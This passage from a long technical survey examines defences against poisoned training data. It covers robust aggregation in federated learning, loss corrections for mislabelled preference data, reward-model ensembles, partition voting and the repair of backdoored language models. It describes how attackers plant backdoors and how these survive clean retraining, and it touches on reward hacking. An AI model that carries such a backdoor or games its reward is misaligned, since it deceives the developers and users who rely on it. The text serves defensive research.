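$$\frac{C}{K^{1/4}} + 4\kappa\zeta,$$

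where $C$ is a constant, $\kappa$ is a version of the rule's robustness coefficient and $\zeta$ measures how much honest participants' data differ. The first term shrinks with more rounds, though halving it takes 16 times as many. The second term stays. If all honest participants had the same kind of data, it would be zero.

### Averaging over time and over groups

When honest updates are less scattered, attackers have less scope to shift the result unnoticed. *Momentum* can reduce the scatter by having each participant send a running average of its recent updates instead of the latest one. If the average gives a weight of 0.9 to the past, as in the experiments of Bolatov and colleagues, random noise falls to about 23% of its previous size, and the push of 0.14 standard deviations that the median allowed shrinks to about 0.03. Momentum suits hospitals, which take part in every round, better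 than phones, which the server may pick only once in months. It does not reduce the scatter caused by lasting differences between participants' data.

*Bucketing* puts updates into random groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages, which differ less than the original updates did. It also lowers the breakdown point, as Wang and colleagues explain. If 5 of 20 participants are hostile, the server forms ten pairs and each hostile participant lands in a different pair, half of the averages are contaminated. A rule that could tolerate almost half of the participants being hostile then fails when only a quarter are.

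Nearest-neighbour mixing, introduced in *Fixing by Mixing*, replaces each update with the average of the updates closest to it. According to Wang and colleagues, this is known to improve robustness when the hostile share is below $\kappa/(8+9\kappa)$. This limit is always less than one ninth, so the guarantee covers only small hostile groups.

Wang and colleagues also examine *clipping*, which shortens any update that is too far from the current estimate. A clipped update pulls on the estimate in proportion to its distance up to a set radius, and with constant strength beyond it. Because distant updates still pull, a hostile group on one side biases the result even when the server starts from the exact honest average. Their alternative uses a *truncated-quadratic* loss, which gives updates beyond the radius no pull at all. In an example with ten honest participants and nine hostile ones clustered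 far away, clipping settled on a biased point, while the new rule converged on the honest average. The new rule also gave the best results in most tests on three standard sets of small images, and it still worked when the server didn't know how many participants were hostile and assumed about half. However, it also ignores honest participants whose updates fall outside the radius, and it doesn't reduce the pull of attackers who stay inside.

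### Giving the server its own data

Here too, a small trusted sample can make training work even when half or more of the participants are hostile. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean dataset and uses it to compute its own update in every round. It gives each participant's update a weight based on how closely its direction matches the server's, ignores updates that point the opposite way, and rescales the rest to the length of its own. In tests on six datasets, where a large share of participants were hostile and used attacks designed against the method, the models were as good as those trained by plain averaging with no attackers.

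Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) agree in *XFED* that a trusted dataset helps, but object that it violates the basic federated learning principle that the server holds no client data. The objection seems too strong, because a server could buy or create the data without taking it from participants. A more serious problem is coverage. If the server's sample contains no cases of the rare disease, the only hospital that treats it may look like an attacker again.

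Other defences train several models on separate groups of participants and combine their predictions. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) notes that these defences give stronger guarantees, but that the guaranteed accuracy drops to zero when even a moderate number of participants are hostile.

### Robustness against privacy

All these defences except voting need the server to compare individual updates. But an attacker who sees an update can sometimes reconstruct the original training records. Systems designed to protect privacy therefore use cryptography to show the server only the total of the updates, which also hides any outliers.

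*GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compute an approximate median without exposing anyone's value. Small committees of participants count how many values fall below the middle of the possible range. If more than half do, the median is in the lower half of the range, and the committees repeat the count at the middle of that half. Twenty counts narrow the range to about a millionth of its original width. The committees work on encrypted shares and add noise to each count, so nobody sees an individual answer. A hostile participant can lie, but each lie changes a count by only one.

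The team tested the protocol with up to a million participants. The busiest participant sent and received nearly a thousand times less data than under the closest competing method. The protocol tolerates up to a quarter of participants being hostile, lower than the median's usual half because the committees also need enough honest members. It has to search separately for every parameter, and it has the same trouble with large models as the median.

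### How exposed are real systems?

Papers on these attacks have often assumed that a fifth or more of the participants are hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argue that this is unrealistic. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of them would control 250 million phones. Phones cost about $25 each to buy, and the attacker would also have to break into them, keep the software up to date and avoid detection. Someone with that much access could make more money by stealing passwords. They put the practical limits at 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which takes deeper access to each device.

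Within those limits, they trained models with plain averaging and no defence:

| Task | Accuracy, no attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper describes plain averaging as highly robust on this evidence, which is generous. One hostile participant in 10,000 lowered the model's accuracy on handwriting by ten percentage points, and the paper elsewhere calls a drop of three to seven points significant for a commercial service. If the server picks 50 participants a round, a hostile participant would be present in only about one round in 200 at that rate.

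The case for simple defences is much stronger. *Norm-bounding* shrinks any update longer than a set length, so attackers lose most of the benefit of sending huge numbers. With this or another robust rule, attacks by 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings. Limiting how much data each participant may contribute worked well against data poisoning. These measures take little computation, and a server can add them without knowing who is hostile.

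The study covered only attacks that try to make a model worse in general. A robust rule may not stop a backdoor, because it only limits how far the model moves from the honest average, and a backdoor may need only a small move. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six backdoor attacks under more realistic conditions than usual. The server chose 10 of 100 participants at random each round, between 1% and 10% of participants were hostile, and participants differed in their data, devices and connections. Random selection alone makes attacks much harder. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 participants to have at least four among the ten chosen in 99% of rounds.

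In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks that had looked almost universally strong became unreliable. On one set of hospital records, three of them had far lower success rates than the strongest attack. On a set of shopping records, one attack did well at a particular share of hostile participants, but at that share the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and on text. Chen and colleagues conclude that earlier research overstated the danger but that backdoors remain a real threat. They tested with at least ten times as many hostile participants as Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits allow, and they used plain averaging with no defence. Using no defence is realistic, though, because only three of the 14 federated learning platforms they surveyed list a rule designed to resist poisoning.

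Mouri and colleagues challenge the cost argument. Most attacks require hostile devices to coordinate their updates over a network that firewalls might detect. In their attack, each device works alone, using only its own data and the sequence of models that the server sends out. The attack got past eight defences on six datasets, and they conclude that federated systems are substantially less secure than people believed. They suggest that malware could infect many phones and then act without further instructions. This removes the need for coordination, but the attacker still has to infect the phones, which was the larger part of the original argument.

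The low limit for model poisoning also depends on the claim that data poisoning is much weaker. Honest software computes an update from the records it receives, and Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that no possible records would produce some updates. Bareilles and colleagues cite more recent work suggesting that the two kinds of attack are closer to equivalent. If that's right, an attacker could do serious harm without breaking into the software, and the relevant limit would be the more generous 0.1%.

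Newer work has started using realistic numbers. The attack in *BadSampler* (2024), for example, stays within all of Shejwalkar and colleagues' limits. Those limits are less realistic when the participants are organisations. In a project with ten hospitals, one hostile member is 10% of the participants and takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on contracts and professionally maintained software to prevent this, and Mouri and colleagues agree that breaching several secure organisations would be extremely difficult. But an attacker might need to breach only one, and a contract doesn't stop a dishonest employee.

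### First results for language models

Language models are too large for most participants to train in full, so federated projects usually have them train a small add-on. The most common method, *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), freezes the original parameters, learns a pair of narrow matrices for each adapted layer, and adds their product to that layer. Participants send only these matrices.

*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that language models trained this way are highly vulnerable to hostile participants and that the traditional statistical defences fail. One possible reason is that different pairs of LoRA matrices can have the same product, so two updates may look far apart but change the model identically. The paper also found patterns that distinguish hostile LoRA updates from honest ones and trained a small classifier to recognise them. The classifier worked on several models and with different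 proportions of hostile participants, but it transferred poorly when trained on one model and used on another, and it may become less reliable as the shared model changes during training. *FedLNS* (2026) points out that such a classifier also needs labelled examples of hostile updates in advance, which a server facing a new attack won't have.

The method in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) avoids labelled examples by learning how groups of updates relate to each other and to earlier versions of the model. In tests with Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, two families of open models, it improved accuracy by 1.21% over existing defences and reduced perplexity by about 13%. The tests asked the models to sort news stories and questions by topic. A chatbot that writes freely is a very different case, because a backdoor in it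 could do far more than put a story in the wrong category.

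## Can training be made to tolerate the bad data that remains?

Checks and robust aggregation rules both let some bad data through. In many preference datasets, only one person rated each pair, so an aggregation rule has nothing to combine. The developer can still change how training uses each record, limit how hard the system optimises against the result, or repair the model afterwards.

### Correcting for a known error rate

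If chance reverses a fraction $e$ of the labels and the developer knows $e$, a change to the loss can cancel the effect on average. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the loss for each record with

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(\text{chosen},\text{rejected}) - e\,L(\text{rejected},\text{chosen})}{1-2e},$$

where $L(a,b)$ is the ordinary DPO loss for ranking $a$ above $b$. With $e=0.2$ the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. Each record then counts as one and a third votes for the reply marked "chosen" and minus a third of a vote for the other.

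Suppose 75 of 100 raters prefer A and random errors reverse a fifth of the labels, leaving 65 recorded votes for A and 35 for B. A's corrected total is $65 \times 1.33 - 35 \times 0.33$, or 75, and B's is 25, so the fitted gap returns to 1.10.

The correction amplifies random variation as well. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the trained model falls short of the best one by at most an amount of order

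$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of records. Holding this bound steady takes 2.8 times as many records when $e$ is 0.2 and 25 times as many when it is 0.4. In the experiments in *Provably Robust DPO*, the corrected loss beat ordinary DPO and label smoothing, a common alternative, including in a test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and GPT-4 as the judge.

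The formula turns a recorded vote share $q$ into $(q-e)/(1-2e)$, which enlarges any recorded lead. If 40 of 100 raters are saboteurs who all vote for B, and B gets 55% of the votes, the correction raises B's share to 58%. It does the same for a worse reply that gets 55% of the votes because raters share a taste for longer replies.

A wrong guess at $e$ also does harm. If no labels were reversed but the developer assumes 20% were, the correction raises A's honest share from 75% to 92% and more than doubles the gap, to 2.40. If A's honest share was above 80%, the corrected share exceeds 100%, and training will widen the gap for as long as it runs.

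A developer could estimate $e$ by having experts recheck a sample, and 300 records would give a rate of 20% to within about 4.5 points. But a correct average can still be wrong for every kind of record. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of clear and close pairs, and chance reverses 5% of the labels on the clear ones and 35% on the close ones. Correcting with the 20% average gives a clear pair with 95% honest support a share of 118%, and a close pair with 60% support a share of only 55%. The correction is too strong for clear pairs and too weak for close ones, where Wu found that errors do most damage.

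Wrong preferences are only one kind of bad record. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish them from low-quality data points, which correcting flipped labels would not fix. They use distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well on the least favourable of many datasets that resemble the one collected.

### Treating bad records as outliers

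Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, don't assume an error rate. Their method, R3M, gives each record $i$ its own adjustment $\delta_i$, so that the probability of the recorded preference becomes

$$\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta_i).$$

Training fits the adjustments together with the reward model and adds a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ to the loss for each one. Most adjustments stay at zero. When a record strongly contradicts the reward model, a nonzero adjustment gives a lower total loss than changing the scores to fit the record.

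With the best value of $\delta_i$, no record can pull on the scores with a strength above $\lambda$. In ordinary training, a vote for a reply that the model gives a 5% chance of being preferred pulls with a strength of 0.95, but with $\lambda=0.5$ it pulls with 0.5. This cap limits the effect of isolated mistakes on clear pairs, which would otherwise have the most influence, but it also reduces the influence of honest minorities. If raters split 75 to 25, the cap widens the fitted gap from 1.10 to 1.61. In the example with 40 saboteurs, it widens B's false lead from 0.20 to 0.37.

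Bukharin and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting with a finite list of prompts and responses, that the squared error in the learned rewards is at most a constant times

$$\frac{s + m}{n},$$

where $s$ is the number of corrupted records, $m$ the number of prompt-response combinations and $n$ the number of records. The error vanishes as the data grows only if $s$ grows more slowly than $n$. That suits a dataset with a few freak errors. It doesn't suit one where a fixed 1% of the raters are hostile, because a dataset ten times as large will then contain ten times as many bad records.

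They tested R3M on three simulated robots, with three kinds of rating error at three strengths. R3M scored higher than standard training in 26 of the 27 cases, although the differences were often smaller than the variation between runs. The hardest kind of error reversed the clearest comparisons. At its highest strength, robots trained the standard way earned 8% to 21% of what a robot trained on the true reward earned, and robots trained with R3M earned 16% to 26%. On dialogue and summarisation, Claude 3 judged a Llama 2 model trained with R3M and DPO better than one trained with DPO alone. The team concludes that both datasets very likely contain a small share of corrupted labels, but the cap might have helped for other reasons.

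SelectiveRM, described in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), trains a reward model on ratings of single responses and leaves out suspect records. It uses optimal transport, a way of matching two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. SelectiveRM matches the recorded ratings to the reward model's predicted ratings, and a match is close when the texts are similar and the ratings agree. If raters marked a response as bad but the model rates similar responses as good, that record has no close match. The method needs to match only a chosen share of the data, so it leaves the records with the worst matches out of that round of training.

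The best share of the data to keep was roughly one minus the error rate, so here too the developer has to guess that rate. The paper estimates it for several public datasets with an automatic label-error finder, which flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of Stanford Human Preferences. The last two figures are probably too high. The HH-RLHF analysis covered 321,600 items, twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that the team split each pair into a "good" and a "bad" response. A rejected answer to an easy question can be better than a chosen answer to a hard one, and a label-error finder would flag both, even if both comparisons were labelled correctly.

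Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM assumes honest records agree with their neighbours more than bad ones do, and that an adversary could break this assumption by making false ratings look systematic.

### Deliberate label flips

Yang and colleagues' defence against reversed labels, Trim-K, relies on the same property as their attack. In their simplified version of DPO, reversing a label changes the total training gradient by a fixed amount, which depends only on how different the two replies are. The developer can therefore calculate how much damage a flip could do on each pair without knowing whether anyone has flipped it. Trim-K deletes the $K$ pairs with the highest potential damage, where $K$ is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A softer version keeps those pairs but gives them less weight.

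After trimming, flips among the remaining pairs can shift the average pull by at most

$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K},$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\delta$ is the highest potential damage among those kept. Trimming also introduces an error of its own, because most of the deleted pairs may have been honest. Yang and colleagues bound the two errors together. But the version of the bound that a developer can calculate from the scores is always larger than the worst case for ordinary DPO, which is the sum of the $K$ highest scores divided by $N$. The theorem limits the damage without proving that trimming reduces it, and the paper says that the guarantee does not rank defences.

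The experiments reversed 30% of the labels in 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, then measured the KL divergence between each trained model and one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. When the attack concentrated on high-impact pairs, Trim-K reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. These conditions were close to ideal for Trim-K, because the attacker reversed the kind of pair it deletes and the developer knew $K$ exactly. Against an attack aimed at a particular model, trimming reduced the divergence by only 9.3% compared with DPO under the same penalty for drift.

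Yang and colleagues call 30% a severe stress test. At smaller attack sizes, the harm from deleting honest data could outweigh the benefit. This matters because the attacks in earlier experiments often needed 5% or less. The guarantee fails if the developer sets $K$ too low, and it covers only models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It also doesn't cover attacks that add new records, as most backdoor attacks do.

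### A few clean labels beside many noisy ones

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses uneven error rates. Pan and several of the others also worked on SelectiveRM. The method sets aside 5% of the training data as clean labels and uses them to estimate two error rates for each noisy record: the chance that raters would mark the response as bad if it were good, and the chance that they would mark it as good if it were bad.

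To estimate these rates, they train a small network that converts each noisy rating into an estimate of the true one. They adjust the network until the converted ratings match the clean ones on similar text, again using optimal transport. They then train the reward model with a corrected loss that uses each record's own rates. If the two rates were equal and the same for every record, this loss would have the same weights as the robust DPO formula.

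The table shows how much of the variation in clean test ratings each method explained. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative score is worse than that.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all records | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM (no clean labels) | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
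| Best rival with clean labels | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Using a separate rate for each record instead of one rate for all accounts for nearly half of the improvement over ordinary training on HelpSteer. The clean labels add less than one might expect, since SelectiveRM did nearly as well without them as the best competing method that used them. On another measure, average absolute error, several competing methods beat CleanRM.

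The better reward models also produced safer systems. The team trained Qwen3-8B against each reward model and scored its responses on HarmBench, a public safety test. The score was 0.665 with the ordinarily trained reward model, 0.727 with SelectiveRM and 0.794 with CleanRM.

The team created the errors itself, by flipping labels at rates that depended on another reward model's predictions. Those rates varied smoothly with the content of the response, which is the kind of pattern the method can learn. Real raters' errors may not vary so smoothly. The method works on single responses marked good or bad, such as users' thumbs ratings, and the paper leaves pairwise comparisons for later work.

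Corrected losses would not remove a backdoor even if the error rates were known exactly. They work by giving true votes more weight, and if the attacker supplied every vote on prompts that contain the trigger, there are no true votes to strengthen. The formula requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, but on those prompts the rate for harmful responses alone is already 1.

### Guarantees for a fixed dataset

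Some theorems allow an attacker to change records in any way, not only by flipping labels. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2025) assume that an adversary has corrupted a fraction $\varepsilon$ of a preference dataset, and ask how far a system trained on it will fall short of the best one. "Offline" means the developer can't collect more data.

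One approach first looks for the reward function and the $1-\varepsilon$ share of the records that fit each other best. The rest of the method depends on *coverage*, meaning how well the data represents the behaviour a system might adopt. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), which extends the approach to several interacting agents, explains that the dataset must contain at least some examples of the behaviour the developer wants to approximate.

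If the data covers every direction in which behaviour can vary, the shortfall grows almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and the developer can use the fitted reward function directly. If coverage is uneven, many reward functions fit the data about equally well. In that case, Mandal, Nika and colleagues plan *pessimistically*. They collect all the plausible reward functions, find the one under which the best behaviour would earn least, and train the system on it. Under one of their weaker coverage conditions, the shortfall grows with the fourth root of $\varepsilon$. Reducing the contaminated fraction from 1% to 0.1% would cut the first bound about tenfold but the second by less than half. Under another condition, a different algorithm achieves a better rate than the fourth root.

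These are upper limits, with further factors for task length and the number of features, so they don't predict the loss in any real system. The theorems also require rewards to be weighted sums of known features, with more general reward models listed as future work. The dependence on coverage is still informative, because a backdoor attacker looks for places where honest data is missing, and a guarantee that requires good coverage everywhere assumes that this best option is unavailable.

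### Optimising with restraint

A developer can also accept that the reward model is flawed and rely on it less where it is uncertain. One way is to train an ensemble of reward models and subtract a penalty when they disagree, for instance by using the average score minus the standard deviation. If five models score a response 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the average is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the pessimistic score is 0.2 and one model's mistake no longer gives the response a high score.

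This works when the models make different mistakes. The models in an ensemble are usually trained on the same records from different random starting points, so they all learn the errors in those records. If planted ratings favour a response, all five models may score it 5. The standard deviation is then zero and the pessimistic score is still 5. The penalty is smallest for the errors that the data supports most consistently, including coordinated lies and raters' shared taste for long answers.

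*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) includes an ensemble of reward models among its baselines. On RewardBench, the ensemble was 0.7 to 2.1 points more accurate than a single reward model in three of four settings, and 1.2 points less accurate in the fourth. An ensemble requires the developer to train and run several large models.

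Their own method uses one model and represents uncertainty inside it. An ordinary reward model turns a response into a long list of numbers, called features, and combines them into a score using fixed weights. The Bayesian version replaces both the features and the weights with probability distributions over non-negative values, and initially assumes that most of these values are close to zero. A feature then has much influence on the score only if the training data support it, which should make the model less likely to rely on weak accidental patterns.

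On test pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the Bayesian reward model reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.488 to 0.123, although length had not been specified as a problem. With 40% of the labels corrupted, it improved accuracy by up to 16.7% over an ordinary reward model, and did about as well as an ordinary model trained with 10% to 20% of the labels corrupted. In best-of-N tests, the ordinary model over-optimised as divergence grew, while the Bayesian model stayed in line with the gold score.

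There is less evidence from human judges. Two experts each compared 50 pairs of answers, one from the original Llama model and one from a version trained against the Bayesian reward model. On average they preferred the trained version 51% of the time and the original 31%, with the rest tied. Because the comparison didn't include a model trained against an ordinary reward model, the result doesn't show how much the Bayesian part helped. The assumption that most features don't matter also doesn't protect against a false pattern that the data strongly supports.

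Early stopping is a simpler method, in which the developer halts training before the proxy's errors dominate, but it requires a trusted measure of when to stop. In the CleanRM experiments, the team stopped every method once its results on validation data had not improved for 30 passes, and ordinary training still did worse than guessing the average on HelpSteer. The validation labels had the same errors as the training labels, so they were a poor guide to when to stop.

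A developer could have experts compare each new version of a system with the previous best. Detecting that the new version wins only 45% of comparisons takes about 800 judgements, and detecting 40% takes about 200. Stopping also gives up improvement that better data would have allowed. In the earlier example where planted ratings affected 1% of responses, stopping at the peak gives a gain of about 0.8, while honest ratings would have allowed 2.0 with 256 draws. And if the experts' prompts don't contain an attacker's trigger, their judgements won't reveal a backdoor at any stage.

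### Voting among models trained on separate data

An ensemble gains much more protection if no two of its models train on the same record. The developer divides the dataset into parts by a fixed rule, such as a hash of each record, so that an attacker's additions can't move other records between parts. The developer then trains one model on each part, and the models vote on the answer. A planted record enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote, whatever it contains.

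Suppose the training data is split into 250 parts, with one model trained on each, and 180 models vote for one answer and 70 for another. Each planted example can switch at most one vote, which cuts the lead of 110 by two. After 54 switches the count is 126 to 124, and a 55th makes it a tie. The developer can therefore certify that 54 planted examples could not have changed this answer. This guarantee holds whatever method the attacker used and requires no list of triggers, but it covers only the input on which the models voted.

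The number of parts the data is split into limits this protection. A unanimous vote among 250 models tolerates at most 124 planted records, and tolerating the 250 documents used in the pretraining experiments would take at least 501 models, all in agreement. Splitting the data further leaves less for each model, and Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The 42,537 comparisons that Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned would make 21 parts of that size. A unanimous vote among 21 models tolerates ten bad records, but their backdoor used 212.

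These difficulties are greater for language models. Dividing the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens into 250 parts would leave about 60 billion for each, enough to train a model of about 3 billion parameters at the ratio of tokens to parameters that Souly and colleagues used. Training the small models might take no more compute than training one large model, but the developer would have to run all 250 for every answer, and none would be as capable as the large one.

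Voting also works only when models can give the same answer. Classifiers can agree on a label such as "spam", but two chatbots asked for advice will almost never write the same paragraph. The models could vote on one token at a time, but an attacker could then change the rest of the answer by flipping only the token with the closest vote.

Starting all the models from one pretrained base and dividing only the preference data among them takes less compute. This could suit reward models, whose votes can match exactly because each model only chooses between two responses. It does not protect against poison in the pretraining text, because all the models would inherit it.

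### Repairing a model after training

If a developer finds planted data only after training, the most reliable repair is to delete it and train again. That is feasible when the poison entered late in training. The K2 Team's fine-tuning used about 2% as many tokens as its pretraining, so going back to the base model and repeating the later stages would take far less compute than starting over. If the poison is in the pretraining text, the developer would have to repeat pretraining, and will be tempted to train the finished model a little more instead.

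Further training on clean data often leaves a backdoor in place because training changes a model only where its output is wrong. A model with a backdoor already behaves well on ordinary prompts. If it gives the right response a probability of 99%, the gradient from that example is scaled by only about 0.01, and the example provides no correction for what the model does when the trigger appears. This may be why the strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' study survived clean post-training.

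Safety training works better when it opposes the planted behaviour, as it did in experiments by Sanderson and colleagues. But it may suppress a backdoor without removing it, since a small amount of poisoned preference data brought one of their backdoors back. Souly and colleagues weakened their backdoors with a small number of corrective examples, though they knew which behaviour to correct.

A developer who has found the poisoned records has the same advantage, because the records usually show both the trigger and the behaviour. The developer can write corrective examples for both and then test the repaired model on the trigger. The tests should also include variations that never appeared in the data, like the later years that set off the backdoor in *PoisonBench*. Repairs for broad misalignment need a similar test, using prompts that resemble the bad training data, because a repair may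 only hide the misalignment.
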